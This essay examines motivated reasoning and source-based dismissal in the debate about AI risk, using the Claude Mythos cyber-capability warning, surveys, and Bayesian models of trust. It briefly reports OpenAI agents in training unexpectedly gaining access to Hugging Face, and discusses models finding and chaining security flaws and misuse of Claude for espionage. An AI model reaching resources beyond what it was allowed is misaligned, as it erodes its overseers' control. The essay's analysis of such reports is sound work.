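# Motivated reasoning and source-based dismissal in the debate about AI

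## Who is arguing, and the ideas needed to follow them

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. In the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), it often affects how people treat sources. Someone may accept or reject a new study based on who published it and whether they like the result, without looking at how the researchers did the work. Distrust of a source can also be sensible, since AI companies have products to sell and their critics have books to sell and causes to promote. It is hard for an observer to tell sensible distrust from motivated reasoning, and sometimes hard for the distrustful person too.

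One warning from 2026 drew both kinds of distrust. In April the AI company Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos, saying that hackers could do great damage with it. Anthropic and its partners said that Mythos could search large bodies of code by itself, then find and combine previously unknown security flaws, fast enough to bring down banks or hospitals within hours. David Sacks, the investor who heads President Trump's council of technology advisers, replied that Anthropic "has a history of scare tactics", according to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the testers had tested the model under easier conditions than it would face in real life, with "sandboxing" (a defence that walls a program off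 from the rest of the computer) turned off. He added that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

Sacks complained that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was meant to frighten people, and Marcus that Mythos did not warrant the fear. Together, these criticisms do not show that nobody serious believed Anthropic. Sacks also said that the world had "no choice" but to take the threat from Mythos seriously, which is roughly the point Marcus disputed. Marcus granted that the demonstration was a proof of concept and a reason to get regulation in order.

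Both charges have cruder versions. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing". A few weeks earlier, the Spanish AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras had attributed such warnings to marketing, distraction and an attempt to shirk responsibility, at a briefing summarised in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026). Neither charge is confined to one side. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia and a strong enthusiast for AI, also thinks the cybersecurity alarm is a sales technique: "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?"

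### Two questions and four positions

The debate about AI mixes two questions: how capable AI is, now and in the next few years, and how dangerous it is. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other.

*Boosters* hold that AI is already very capable and mostly beneficial, and they expect fast progress. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes Huang, a booster, calling the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense", and notes that he sells more chips the more AI grows. The *alarmed camp* agrees that AI is very capable but thinks it is, or soon will be, capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found an AI safety nonprofit, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

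The word *skeptic* can mean a capability skeptic, who doubts claims about what AI can do, or a danger skeptic, who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic danger. Huang is a danger skeptic but not a capability skeptic. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, expects very powerful AI to arrive only gradually. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses a podcast interview to reconstruct his argument that the catastrophic risks are overstated because defences will keep pace with threats, as they have with earlier technologies. Marcus is harder to classify. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he calls extinction by 2030 a fantasy and denies that today's systems are superintelligent, but he thinks AI is already causing harm and that the power of the leading companies is itself highly dangerous.

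| Position | How capable is AI? | How dangerous is it? | Named example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Very capable, improving fast | Mostly beneficial | Huang: end-of-humanity talk is "complete nonsense" (Axios) |
| Alarmed camp | Capable enough now or soon | Possibly catastrophic | Christiano: "meaningful risk" of losing control (Chivers) |
| Skeptic about rapid capability and catastrophe | Great power will come only gradually | Risks overstated and manageable | LeCun (Koçak and colleagues) |
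| Capability skeptic who sees serious harm | Well short of superintelligence | Real harms today, no extinction soon | Marcus |

Many people don't fit any of these rows. Amodei warns of disaster but also insists that he appreciates AI's benefits more than the self-described optimists do (Fortune, 2025). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and for that reason does not want Amodei's company trusted to set the pace.

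Surveys show that researchers' views don't divide neatly either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures sum to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, so the percentages are rough. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 authors, found that nearly half of those who expected good outcomes on balance still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely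 bad ones, such as human extinction.

Many researchers belong to the alarmed camp. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similar permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

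Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract chains of argument from eight years of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. Beliefs about causes accounted for 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts for 26%. Disputes over present facts made up 19%, about half of what the number of factual premises would predict. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe current technology in much the same way. They disagree about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the reasons they give on air may not be why they hold their views. But if the pattern holds more widely, a finding about what a model did last month will rarely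 settle the larger argument by itself, because two people can fully accept it and still disagree.

### Weighing a finding

Some vocabulary from probability theory makes it easier to say when a disagreement is innocent. A *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence: how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' rule combines them. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

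**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into a well-defended network unaided. Then a test produces a result that is eight times as likely if the model can do this as if it can't.

- Prior odds: 1 to 4
- Likelihood ratio: 8
- Posterior odds: 8 to 4, or 2 to 1

The reader should now think the claim is about 67% likely. A second reader who starts at odds of 1 to 100 and accepts the same likelihood ratio ends at 8 to 100, or about 7%. Both read the same study and judged it equally strong, and neither reasoned badly, though one of them may have started with a poor prior. So if people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, that does not prove that somebody is biased.

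*Source discounting* means giving a finding less weight because of who reports it, which lowers the likelihood ratio in the formula. If the company behind the test might well have announced an impressive result even if the claim were false, the reader might cut the ratio from 8 to 2, and the odds would rise only to 1 to 2. *Dismissal* means giving the finding little or no weight without examining its content. The ratio is then 1 or close to it, and the odds stay at or near 1 to 4 whatever the study contains. Marcus was scathing about the Mythos announcement, but he did not dismiss it in this sense, because he looked at how the test worked.

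Discounting can also be selective. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus accepted Coxon's account of what people inside the companies think, since Coxon had worked at two of them for about three years in total. He gave much less weight to Coxon's views on how an extinction would happen, a subject outside Coxon's expertise.

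Motivated reasoning occurs when the conclusion a person wants determines the likelihood ratio they assign to the evidence. A reader who wants a claim to be false finds reasons to call the evidence weak, and would have called the same evidence strong had it pointed the other way. People also sometimes treat a fact as telling when its likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning that the fact is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Two months after the first Mythos announcement, Anthropic released the model with added safeguards, and Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw this as an old routine of "scare, hype, release". It may be, but a company that sincerely wanted to give others time to repair their software would probably also have released the model eventually.

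Each side has a psychological explanation for the other's views. According to a comparison of three books on AI by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics project at the University of Texas, the capability skeptics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna blame AI hype on self-serving bias, the habit of processing information to suit one's own interests. Richard Susskind, who is more hopeful about the technology, accuses its doubters of "technological myopia", or judging AI's long-term potential by the faults of its current version. Either explanation may be right about particular people, but neither shows whether a given study is sound.

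The last term is *overclaim*, a statement that goes further than the study it is based on. A study might show that a model broke into a test system with one defence switched off. It would be an overclaim to say that the model can break into anything, or that it is useless against real defences if nobody tested it against them.

### From paper to headline

Few people read a finding in its original form. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic's threat intelligence team published a report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on hackers who had used the company's Claude models to attack other organisations. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic presented the case as part of a wider trend, writing that cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point" and that tests showed AI's cyber abilities doubling in six months. The company described an attack carried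 out "without substantial human intervention". Murray (2025) wrote more carefully, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, that the hackers had automated a significant part of an effort against around 30 organisations.

The debate moved to politics and social media within hours. Common Dreams reported that Senator Chris Murphy warned about unregulated AI the same day. LeCun, then at Meta, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that seek rules to shut out their competitors. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that Sacks had made much the same accusation. The Stack collected a different complaint from security specialists. One of them, writing as djnn, pointed out that the report lacked the details such documents normally include, like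 the internet domains and file signatures that let other defenders look for the same attackers. The security firm Volexity had included such details in its own report on AI-assisted hackers a month before. Anthropic could have answered djnn's complaint by publishing the missing details, but no further data could have answered LeCun's argument, which was about Anthropic's motives.

A story can become more exaggerated each time it is retold, because each version is shorter than the last and qualifications are the easiest thing to cut. In late July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents in a training session had unexpectedly gained access to Hugging Face, an online repository of machine-learning tools. A month later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was telling a very large audience about three successive "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously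 misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" but objected to the language. By October, Higgins (2026) was playing the incident down in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writing that the agents had not been "hacking" at all and had merely followed a logical path that nobody had properly closed off. This is a fair point about the agents' intent, but their access was still unplanned.

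A warning is easiest to dismiss once it has spread to readers who have little more than a name and a slogan to judge it by. Coxon's warning had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which described him as a low-level employee with four months on the job. Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but defended his record, saying that Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI and that people were spreading falsehoods about his career. Neither the size of Coxon's audience nor his work history is evidence about what AI can do.

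### Old evidence and false announcements

Habits of trust and distrust matter more when the facts change quickly, as they have in AI. In Field's survey, published in early 2025, only 27% of the experts thought that existing machine learning methods could produce an AI better at research than the best human scientists. SMC Spain reported that by late September 2026 OpenAI had announced that it had solved one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, and that mathematicians had accused the company of plagiarism. Even a careful view of AI based on the models of 2024 may be out of date.

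Some announcements, though, have been false. In 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, claimed that the company's Opus model could read source code and identify complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". According to The Stack, the security researcher Sean Heelan looked at the published example and found that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience.

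Two years later Anthropic made a similar claim about Mythos. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 problems in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Those figures appear in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, an article built around an industry source who calls Anthropic's warnings hype. Ignoring the company on this subject was right during the Opus episode in 2024, but anyone who kept doing so because of that episode would have been wrong in 2026.

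## Motivated reasoning: what it is and how experiments detect it

People tend to believe things that suit them, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether wanting something to be true causes people to believe it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Ziva Kunda gave an account of how it could, and much later work builds on it. She distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants one particular answer. Kunda called both kinds of reasoning "motivated", but most people now use the term only for the directional kind.

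People often reason better when they want to be accurate. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought harder and relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Telling people they would have to justify their judgments made no difference if they had already seen the information. Wanting to be accurate also doesn't help when the best method a person has is a bad one, and extra effort can then make the answer worse.

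Kunda argued that people with directional goals can't simply believe what they like, because they need a case that would persuade a neutral observer. So they search their memories for facts and rules that support the answer they want. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures. She doesn't notice that her search was lopsided, or that she would have remembered different things if she had hoped for a different answer. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, called this an "illusion of objectivity". If the student can't find enough support, she has to accept the unwelcome answer, and people often do.

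Motivated reasoning is hard to spot in an argument about AI because the reasons people give are often true and relevant. Somebody who badly wants Anthropic's warning about Mythos to be empty can point out that the testers had turned sandboxing off, and so can somebody with no stake in it. The two would differ in what they failed to look for, and in whether they'd have raised the same objection to a result they liked.

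The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the double standard as two questions. People ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they welcome and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't. They can usually answer yes to the first, because nearly every claim has some evidence in its favour, and no to the second, because nearly every study has some weakness.

### What it is not

People often use "confirmation bias" to mean motivated reasoning. The political scientists Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, use it more narrowly, for seeking out information that supports what one already believes. They separate this from disconfirmation bias, which is picking apart information that goes against the belief and thinking up counterarguments. Both can serve a directional goal if the person wants to keep their belief. But people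 can also believe something they hope is false. A member of the alarmed camp may expect AI to be catastrophic and dread being right, yet still favour that belief by reading little except evidence of danger.

Motivated reasoning also differs from lying, because a liar knows the truth. A company spokesman who has convinced himself of an inflated result may issue the same press release as one who inflates it on purpose, but only the first is engaged in motivated reasoning. Ignorance is different too. Someone whose picture of AI is merely out of date will change their mind when they see a newer model, without first looking for reasons not to.

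### Students and the death penalty

The experiment that researchers have most often copied and criticised is about capital punishment. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The two studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that a difference in quality could not explain how students rated the studies.

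The students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other one −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, rating both negatively but the one they disagreed with much lower. After reading the same mixed evidence, each group reported that its original opinion had grown stronger.

Later research has supported the finding about ratings, but mostly not the finding that opinions harden. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got strikingly similar results. Unlike Lord and his colleagues, they also randomly assigned other people to receive different amounts of evidence for and against. Those people's opinions moved towards the evidence they were given, whichever side they had started on. The original experiment had no such comparison group, and it relied on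 students' own impressions of how far they had moved. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, likewise concluded that mixed evidence does drive people's opinions further apart, but infrequently.

So a person can call a study bad and still change their view because of it. If the same holds in the debate about AI, a booster or skeptic who publicly scorns a paper may have privately shifted a little, and counting scornful posts would underestimate how much evidence changes people's minds.

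### A test about AI

Opinions about the quality of a study have no answer key. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, got round this by giving German adults a small piece of arithmetic about AI with one correct answer. In their first experiment, 1,692 people read about a supposed survey of residents who had applied for parking permits. Some of the applications had gone to specialised clerks and the rest to a fully automated AI system. One version of the table looked like this, without the last column:

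| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 348 of 446 = 78.0% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 202 of 243 = 83.1% |

The question was whether the clerks or the AI performed better. The clerks had more satisfied customers, 348 against 202, but only because they handled more applications. The AI's share of satisfied customers was about five percentage points higher. To answer correctly, a reader has to work out the proportions, or at least see the need to, and a reader in a hurry can find support for either answer.

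Hemesath and Tepe also made a version with the numbers swapped, so that the clerks did better. Two further versions served as controls, with the same figures but rows labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". If people who like AI were better or worse at sums in general, the difference would show up in these tables too. Before seeing any table, participants answered questions about their attitudes towards AI, such as whether it excited them, made them uncomfortable or seemed useful. They also said whether the government should regulate AI more strictly.

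Feelings about AI made no difference to who got the parking question right when the labels were neutral, but they made a large difference with the real labels. People at the ends of the attitude scale were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to find the correct answer when it suited their attitude, and more than 20 points less likely when it clashed. The effect was smaller for people with milder feelings.

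A second experiment, with 2,464 people, used two other cases. One table compared safety-critical incidents in self-driving and conventional cars, and attitudes mattered about as much as they had for parking permits. The other compared AI with psychiatric experts at predicting which prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release. On that table, people did worse than the control group when the right answer went against their attitude, but no better when it suited them. The researchers had planned a fourth case, on detecting tumours, but dropped it because they had accidentally reversed some of the labels and values.

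Views on regulation had much less influence. They made no significant difference for parking permits. They had a mild effect for self-driving cars, but Hemesath and Tepe advise treating it with caution because the control group also showed a slight pattern. An unwelcome answer clearly lowered accuracy only in the recidivism case, by up to 15 points. The measure of these views was also weaker, because the questions on regulation were so weakly related to one another that the researchers used just one. Still, the result suggests that ordinary Germans were reacting to AI itself more than defending a political position on it.

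### Complaints that contradict each other

Experiments can also examine the excuses people use. *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery* (Clark, Kerry and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 7,040 American adults, who read short descriptions of research. In the main comparison, half the participants read that liberals were more intolerant than conservatives, and the other half read the reverse in otherwise identical text.

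Readers whose own side looked bad were more offended and more inclined to keep the finding from the public. In the later experiments, they were also more likely to call the writing unclear and to say that data could not answer such a question. The last experiment added pairs of incompatible complaints. The table gives the estimated change in agreement, on a seven-point scale, when readers saw their own side described as the intolerant one.

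| Complaint | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| The study needs a much larger sample | +0.46 | +0.99 |
| Talking to a few people would be more informative | +0.32 | +0.44 |
| The researchers are clearly unintelligent | +0.34 | +0.74 |
| The researchers use their high intelligence to manipulate people | +0.55 | +1.14 |
| The research is preposterous | +0.68 | +1.78 |
| The finding is old news | +0.33 | +0.30 |

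Clark and colleagues call this "overkill", since offended readers seemed willing to use whatever complaint was available. Their design supports that for the group but not for any one person, because each reader saw only one complaint from each pair for a given finding. Nobody could call the same researchers both stupid and cunning. Some of the evidence is also weak. The first two experiments gave mixed results, and the second found almost no sign that offence made people report confusion. In the last experiment, reading that male mentors were more helpful than female ones barely affected complaints about sample size or about the finding being old news.

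Anthropic's critics also contradicted each other over Mythos, but the conflicting claims came from different people, so they don't show that any one critic was inconsistent.

### Motive or prior?

In all these experiments, people judged welcome results more leniently. But the people who would welcome a result are mostly those who already thought it was true. Kunda reports that this was the most damaging criticism of the early research. For every study that seemed to show wishful thinking, a critic could say that the subjects had merely found one conclusion more plausible, given their prior beliefs.

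Druckman and McGrath made the same point about climate change. A man who doubts that humans are warming the planet might read a scientific report that says they are and a news article that calls the idea a hoax, and trust the article. He may want to keep doubting, or he may sincerely think that climate scientists are unreliable and the newspaper is reliable, and be trying to get the right answer. His belief is the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from a survey which explanation is true. Even if the report makes him more doubtful, his reasoning needn't be motivated, because someone who thinks a speaker is well informed but hostile to his interests may sensibly do the opposite of what the speaker advises.

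If the man distrusts the source, one he does trust could change his mind, but if he is protecting a conclusion, a better source won't help much. Druckman and McGrath claim only that the climate research offers little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning, not that it is rare.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, identified a problem with the two standard experimental designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods but switch the outcome, as Lord and colleagues and Clark and colleagues did. In the other, they attribute the same message to a political party the reader either supports or opposes. Both designs are supposed to change only how much the reader wants the message to be true. But switching the outcome can also change how plausible it is, and switching the party changes who is vouching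 for it. Random assignment can't separate these effects because both changes occur at once.

Clark and colleagues knew about the objection that prior beliefs could explain their findings, and they tried to weaken it. An implausible result may be a fair reason to suspect a small sample or a careless researcher, but it is harder to see why it should make the writing less clear. They admit that prior beliefs could still explain many of the findings. Their early experiments also found the least support for the complaint about unclear writing, which is the one that prior beliefs explain least well.

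### Designs that pull the two apart

One solution is to study people who hope for one thing and believe another. In *Wishful Thinking*, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) gave evidence about day care to people who believed that home care was better for children. Some of them had a reason to wish otherwise. This conflicted group rated a study more favourably when its results supported day care, which matched their wishes but contradicted their prior belief. Their belief that home care was superior then fell steeply, from an average of 7.7 to 4.9, while the beliefs of people without the conflict hardly changed. Priors alone make this difficult to explain, though the conflicted group had only 18 members.

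In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) designed an experiment in which prior beliefs cancel out. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans to estimate numbers on political subjects. One question gave the US murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. People had to give their median, the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. If someone answered 50, a message then told them either that the true answer was greater than 50 or that it was less. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and they had to judge which source had sent it.

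The person has already said that the answer is as likely to be above 50 as below it. So, by their own lights:

- True News would send "greater than 50" if the answer is above 50, which has a probability of 1/2.
- Fake News would send "greater than 50" if the answer is below 50, which also has a probability of 1/2.

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message contains no information about its source. This holds whether the person's prior was high or low, because the message is always relative to their own guess. Anyone who finds one message more believable than the other must be basing that judgment on something else.

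Most people had a preference of this kind. On average, they thought a message that favoured their political party was 9 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't. Thaler found the effect on eight of his nine political topics and replicated it a year later with new participants. It was larger among strong partisans. On the political topics, people even trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. Many had guessed wrong in the direction their party would like, and the Fake News messages pointed further in that direction. People did not trust Fake News more on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States.

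The design leaves open another explanation, because the same pattern would appear if people gave a hasty first guess and then, on seeing the message, thought again and settled on a figure closer to their party's view. Thaler can't rule this out completely, but he found that people spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones, about 15 seconds each.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used a different property of Bayes' rule, which is that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 4 and meets two independent pieces of evidence, with likelihood ratios of 8 and 1/2, ends at 1 to 1 whichever comes first. A motivated reasoner's final odds may depend on the order, because someone who learns early which answer they'd like can interpret everything afterwards with that in mind. If they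 learn it last, they have already interpreted the other evidence.

In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans considered real proposals from state ballots. Every proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read an argument for or against the proposal, and saw either the politicians' positions or the argument first, at random. Showing participants their own party in favour, rather than the other party, raised support by about 12 percentage points. Motivated reasoning predicts a larger effect when people see the politicians' positions first, but the best estimate was slightly smaller, and the data rule out an increase of more than about one point. People did rate arguments more highly when they fitted their existing opinion, which is the classic symptom of motivated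 reasoning. But comparing the two orders, which is the test that separates motive from prior beliefs, found no evidence of it.

The second experiment left out the parties and had another 1,500 participants write a case for or against each proposal. Their side was chosen at random, and they could win a bonus for being persuasive. Everyone read the same kind of background information and did the same task, but some learned their side before reading and others afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing in favour ended up about 7 points more supportive than people arguing against. Among those who learned it before reading, the gap was nearly 12 points.

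An order effect could have causes besides motive. People who know what they'll have to write may just concentrate on the parts they can use, and Little and Nunnari accept that no experiment of this type can attribute the whole effect to motive. They also found no clear evidence that people remembered helpful facts better. But in a debate conducted largely in public, the cause may matter less than the fact that knowing your side before you read changes what you come to believe.

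Thaler found that party motives affected people's reasoning and Little and Nunnari didn't in their first experiment, most likely because they asked about different subjects. Thaler asked about guns, crime and climate change, on which partisans already have positions to defend, while few people have feelings about an unfamiliar ballot proposal. AI can be either kind of subject, depending on the reader. Someone with no settled view who reads about a new model resembles a participant in the first ballot experiment. A columnist, a lobbyist or an employee of an AI company usually knows which side they'll argue before they start reading. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, and the same could well be true of people who argue about AI for a living.

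### Does the German experiment escape the objection?

Hemesath and Tepe's experiment avoids part of this problem. It asked participants which row of a table did better, which they could work out from the table itself. Distrusting whoever compiled the table would be no reason to get the sum wrong. The neutral labels also rule out the explanation that enthusiasts and doubters simply differed in arithmetic.

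But people's prior beliefs can still affect their answers if they are unsure of their calculations, and many evidently were. Only 52% of answers in the parking experiment were correct, when random guessing would get 50%. In the experiments on self-driving cars and recidivism, 66% and 61% were correct.

Suppose a woman thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that an AI handles permits better than clerks do. Her table shows that the clerks do better, and she calculates this correctly, but she knows that she gets such calculations right only 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio of her result in favour of the AI is therefore 0.4 divided by 0.6, or 2/3. Multiplying her initial odds by 2/3 leaves odds of 2 to 1 that the AI did better, so she chooses the AI and is marked wrong. If the rows had been labelled A and B, she would have had no prior expectation, so she would have trusted her calculation and been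 right 60% of the time. This example reproduces the German pattern, including the flat result in the control group, without assuming that she wants either side to do better.

A little evidence counts against this explanation. If uncertainty about arithmetic were the cause, the effect should shrink among better-educated people, who got more answers right. Hemesath and Tepe found no substantial difference by education, but they warn that their sample was too small to test subgroups reliably. They also concede that respondents may have treated the table as one more signal to weigh against what they already believed. They propose repeating the experiment with the figures credited to an independent scientific body or to a partisan think tank, which would directly test source discounting about AI.

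The experiment shows that attitudes to AI affect how people read simple numbers about it, but not whether the cause is what they want to be true or what they expect to be true. A government hoping to win over doubters with a table of results would need a different remedy for each cause. Making the arithmetic clearer, such as by printing the percentages, should help people who were relying on an expectation, but would do less for people who were protecting a conclusion.

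### Is one side worse than the other?

Psychologists have studied this question mostly in American liberals and conservatives. In 2019, *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, by Peter Ditto and colleagues, pooled experiments that gave people matched information with welcome or unwelcome conclusions, and reported that both groups were biased to a similar degree. Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed this in a reply, *False Equivalence*. Even identical scores would be hard to interpret, because switching the conclusion is one of the designs that Tappin and colleagues criticised. The two groups could get the same score even if one was influenced by what it wanted to be true and the other by what it already believed.

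The newer experiments give conflicting results on whether conservatives or liberals are more prone to motivated reasoning. In the last experiment by Clark and colleagues, the effects of seeing one's own side described as intolerant averaged 1.09 for conservatives and 0.46 for liberals. Conservatives may have stronger motives, or they may trust academic psychologists less to begin with, which would make them quicker to reject an insulting finding without any extra wishful thinking. Thaler, whose design removes the trust explanation, found weak evidence that Democratic supporters were somewhat more prone, but he thought his unrepresentative sample of Republicans might be responsible. Little and Nunnari did not find much difference between the parties.

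None of these experiments compares AI boosters with skeptics of either kind, or with the alarmed camp. The German one comes closest, but Hemesath and Tepe combined enthusiasts and doubters into a single measure of how well the right answer suited each person, so their main results don't show which group misread the tables more. It would be wrong to assume that the camps are equally biased, or to apply a result about American political parties to them.

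Researchers could use Thaler's method to compare motivated reasoning in boosters and capability skeptics. They could ask people in both camps to guess what share of a set of programming tasks a new model completes, then tell each person that the answer is higher or lower than their guess. A booster who reasons from wishes should find "higher" more believable, and such a skeptic should find "lower" more believable. If one camp showed a bigger gap in belief between the two messages, its members might only care more about the answer, because Thaler's design can't separate how strongly people want an answer to be true from how much that desire sways their judgment.

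## When distrust of a source is reasonable, and when it is not

Two people can read the same warning from an AI company and reach very different conclusions just because they disagree about how trustworthy the company is, even if neither wants the warning to be true or false. A simple model of an unreliable source helps show how far apart they can reasonably be, and which kinds of distrust are mistakes.

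### A model of an unreliable source

Suppose a company announces that its new AI system is dangerous. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann devised a model for cases where the reader doesn't know whether a source is reliable. With probability *r*, the company is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise, it announces "danger" with probability *a*, whatever the facts are. A reader who thinks AI companies use warnings as advertising will give *a* a high value.

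The likelihood ratio compares how probable the warning is in two situations:

- If the system is dangerous, a reliable company always warns and an unreliable one warns with probability *a*. The total is r + (1 − r)a.
- If the system is safe, a reliable company doesn't warn, so a warning can only come from an unreliable one. The total is (1 − r)a.

**likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)**

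This equals 1 + r/((1 − r)a), so a warning counts for more as *r* rises and for less as *a* rises. The ratio can't fall below 1, so in this model a warning may be worthless but never makes danger less likely.

Two readers both think there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. The trusting reader thinks the company is 90% likely to be reliable and that an unreliable company would issue a warning half the time. Her ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19, so her estimate rises to 50%. The wary reader thinks the company is 30% likely to be reliable and that an unreliable one would warn 90% of the time. His ratio is 0.93 divided by 0.63, or about 1.5, so his estimate rises only to about 7%.

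The warning also changes what they think of the company. If *p* is the reader's prior for danger, Bayes' rule gives:

**new trust = pr / (pr + (1 − r)a)**

| | Trusting reader | Wary reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company is reliable (*r*) | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that it would warn regardless (*a*) | 50% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of the warning | 19 | about 1.5 |
| Belief in danger, before and after | 5% → 50% | 5% → 7% |
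| Trust in the company, before and after | 90% → 47% | 30% → 2% |

Both readers lost trust because the company told them something they found unlikely. If it then warns about an unrelated danger, which they also put at 5%, the trusting reader's estimate will rise to 13% and the wary reader's to 5.1%. Both readers have followed the rules of probability. The wary one now gives the company's warnings almost no weight, although nobody has shown that it was wrong about anything.

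Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, disagree with the traditional textbook view that attacking the speaker is a fallacy. They point out that it is sensible to treat medical advice from a doctor differently from medical advice on an anonymous blog, and show that the quality of a message and the reliability of its source combine into a single likelihood ratio.

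Trust in a company matters when it reports a test result instead of just asserting a conclusion. Suppose a test comes out positive for 80% of systems that can break into a well-defended network and 10% of those that can't. For anyone who saw the test themselves, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 8. If the company reports the result, the ratio is 5.5 for the trusting reader and 1.3 for the wary one. More trust can't raise the ratio above 8, because even an honest report is no stronger evidence than the test itself.

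### Mrs Stewart's telepathy

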